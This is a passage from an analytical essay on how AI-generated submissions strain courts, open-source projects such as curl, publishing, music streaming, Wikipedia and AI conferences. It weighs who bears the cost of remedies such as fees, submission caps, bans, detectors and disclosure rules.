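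The database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show what share of filings contain them. Judges miss some of them. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), an appeals court threw out a trial judge's order because it relied on two cases that didn't exist.

Opposing lawyers have the best reason to check a brief, but they miss fabricated quotations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't alerted the judges to the fabrications.

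Checking that a cited case exists is much cheaper than checking that it supports the argument. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs a minute to look up each one. The lookups cost $100, and free software can do much of the work. Checking that the cases support the argument requires reading them, which at 15 minutes a case takes five hours and costs $1,500. Automatic lookups should make invented cases rarer, but they won't catch a real case that a model has misdescribed.

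Courts can make the person who filed a brief pay for the work of checking it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge handling a dispute found some of the decisions cited in a brief persuasive, looked them up, and discovered that they didn't exist. He ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000, mostly to cover his time.

American federal rules already made lawyers responsible for what they file, and some judges now also require them to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked its output. The number of known filings with AI mistakes has kept rising. More people use AI each year and more people look for its mistakes, so the rise doesn't prove that sanctions fail. But many of those caught have no lawyer, so the threat of losing a professional licence doesn't deter them.

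### Open-source projects

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security holes, spending about $100,000 on 87 confirmed ones. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real security hole, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg judged about a fifth of that year's reports to be AI-generated rubbish. Three or four people examined each report, for half an hour to three hours. If three people each spend an hour on a report, finding one real security hole takes 20 hours of work when 15% of reports are genuine and 60 hours when 5% are.

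The project stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. By April, Stenberg reported that the rubbish reports had almost disappeared, but he was spending hours a day on security reports because so many good ones were arriving, nearly all written with AI. Ending the payments probably discouraged people who sent in guesses for money. AI models had also become much better at finding bugs by then, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. Either way, the better submissions gave the project more genuine faults to fix and didn't shorten the queue.

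Other projects have restricted who can contribute, or how. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has banned AI-written contributions since 2024. The terminal program Ghostty first required people to disclose AI use, then accepted AI-written changes only for problems its maintainers had already agreed to fix, and later required someone to vouch for new contributors. The drawing software tldraw began closing all pull requests from outsiders in January 2026, as Pi does with those from people its maintainers don't trust. These rules save reviewing time, but when a project closes changes automatically, without review, its maintainers don't learn how many good ones they have lost.

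### Books, music and Wikipedia

In a 2026 working paper, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books released on Amazon had roughly tripled since language models became widely available, while the average new book attracted less interest from readers. Since 2023 Amazon has limited users of its self-publishing service to three new titles a day and required them to disclose AI-generated text to the company. The limit still allows more than 1,000 titles a year, so it can stop bulk uploads by a program but affects almost nobody else.

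The music streaming service Deezer reports that it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, or 10% of its uploads. By April 2026 it received about 75,000 a day, or 44%. These figures imply that other uploads rose only from about 90,000 to 95,000 a day, so AI-generated tracks account for nearly all of the growth.

Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations. These tracks made up 1 to 3% of listening in 2026, more than the year before. Deezer judged 85% of those plays to be fraudulent, meaning someone had used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties, and it refused to pay for them. The figures rely on Deezer's own detector, which it also sells, and leave out any AI music the detector misses.

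Wikipedia's volunteers normally discuss an article for a week before deleting it. In August 2025 the English-language site began letting administrators delete an article immediately if it contains signs that nobody checked the AI's output, such as a sentence addressed to the person who requested the text or a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Administrators can use the rule to remove bad articles quickly without guessing from the style whether AI wrote them. The rule doesn't work if someone removes the obvious signs but leaves the false claims in place. In March 2026 the site banned AI-generated article text, with exceptions for uses such as copyediting.

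### When more submissions are worth having

The number of good works can rise even when average quality falls. Suppose that out of 1,000 new books, 10 are loved by many readers. If output triples to 3,000 and the share of such books halves to 0.5%, there will be 15. Reimers and Waldfogel found signs of this on Amazon. The average book got worse, but some of the more successful books in each category, below the very top, were better than before. The researchers estimate a modest gain for readers.

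Readers can gain from having many more books because nobody has to read them all. Reviews and sales help people find the good ones, and most bad ones go unnoticed. A judge must deal with every filing, so a bad one delays everybody else's case. Peer review is more like a court, since a conference owes each author a decision. Sorting by popularity also has limits. In the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

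Automatic scoring lets a contest take far more entrants. The hedge fund WorldQuant runs a contest in which students build mathematical models to forecast price movements, and software can check the forecasts against later prices. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest* that sign-ups nearly doubled to about 156,000 in 2026, which the company attributes to AI. About 28% of participants came from Africa, and the winner was a Nigerian student who had taught himself quantitative finance. WorldQuant recruits from the contest and benefits from a large field, and sign-ups do not measure the quality of the models. Still, an entry rule based on reputation might well have excluded the winner.

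AI can also help people with few other options. Someone facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an AI-drafted argument than with none, even if a court has to check it more carefully. The person reviewing curl's security reports needs to know whether the bug is real, and a good report is valuable whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Who pays for each remedy

Every rule that reduces the flood puts a burden on somebody and turns away some good work.

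| Remedy | Who bears most of the burden | Whom it can wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | Submitters with little money | Good submitters who can't pay |
| Cap on submissions | Prolific authors and large groups | Newcomers with several good papers |
| Ban on AI | People who obey it | Authors of good AI-assisted work |
| Reputation requirement | Newcomers | Strangers with something useful to offer |
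| Disclosure | People who answer honestly | Honest users whom reviewers then distrust |
| AI detector | People it flags, and whoever hears their appeals | People whose own writing resembles AI text |
| Compulsory reviewing by authors | Authors, and anyone whose paper they review badly | Authors with no qualified colleague |

A fee replaces the effort that AI removed. In the earlier example, a $50 fee would deter the author who can expect only $20 and keep the one who can expect $300. But $50 is an hour's pay for some researchers and a week's for others. IJCAI, another AI conference, reduced this problem in 2026 by waiving its $100 fee for people who submitted only one paper. A journal could also take a $50 deposit and return it for any serious paper. If reviewers misjudged 5% of serious papers, a strong author would lose $2.50 on average, while a weak author who forfeited the deposit nine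 times in ten would lose $45. The strong author would still need $50 up front.

Caps on submissions are easy to enforce, but they ignore quality. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Among papers that reached full review, ICLR accepted these about half as often as others, but its figures imply that they still made up roughly 450 of the 5,355 accepted papers. A limit of one such paper per author is much less strict than a ban, though it can hurt an established researcher who arrives from another field. ICLR also worries that the limit will lead qualified reviewers to accept credit on papers they didn't work on so that the real authors can submit more. ICML has a narrower rule for people who split one study into many papers. It requires an author's related submissions to cite and discuss each other, which makes the splitting easier for reviewers to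 notice.

Detectors wrongly flag too many people to be used to decide who broke the rules. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the roughly 60,000 reviews at ICLR 2026 that were not fully AI-generated would still flag about 300 reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors that often classified human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. Even a correct score is easy to misread. NeurIPS found that 28.2% of 969 position papers received the maximum score from Pangram's detector, which means that every part of the text seemed to contain some AI writing, not that AI wrote all of it. ICLR uses detectors more sensibly, to choose which papers people examine, and acts only if a person finds concrete evidence of a violation.

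Disclosing AI use takes little effort, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes it a mandatory section of every paper. The disclosure gives reviewers useful information if authors are honest. But someone who conceals AI use faces no penalty unless caught, and Kim and colleagues' survey suggests that many people will break a rule they don't expect anyone to enforce.

Heavy penalties can make up for a low chance of being caught, but they also fall on people who did nothing wrong. When arXiv bans all of a paper's authors, it also bans those who never saw the faulty passage. ICML's 497 rejected papers presumably had many co-authors who had followed the rules. There is a case for penalizing co-authors, because they are well placed to check each other's work, but they can do little about the reviews a colleague writes in private.

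Compulsory reviewing requires the people who create the work to help check it, which is fair in principle and raises the number of reviewers. It also brings in people who would rather not review. All 398 reviewers in ICML's count of violations had been required to review.

A conference can also try to improve papers before submission. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a free AI tool that gives authors private comments on their drafts. Among theorists who answered a survey after using it for ICML, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The tool moves some checking to the author, who knows the work best, and excludes nobody. But it won't reduce the number of submissions, and reviewers may find it harder to recognise a weak paper if its author has fixed only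 what the tool noticed.
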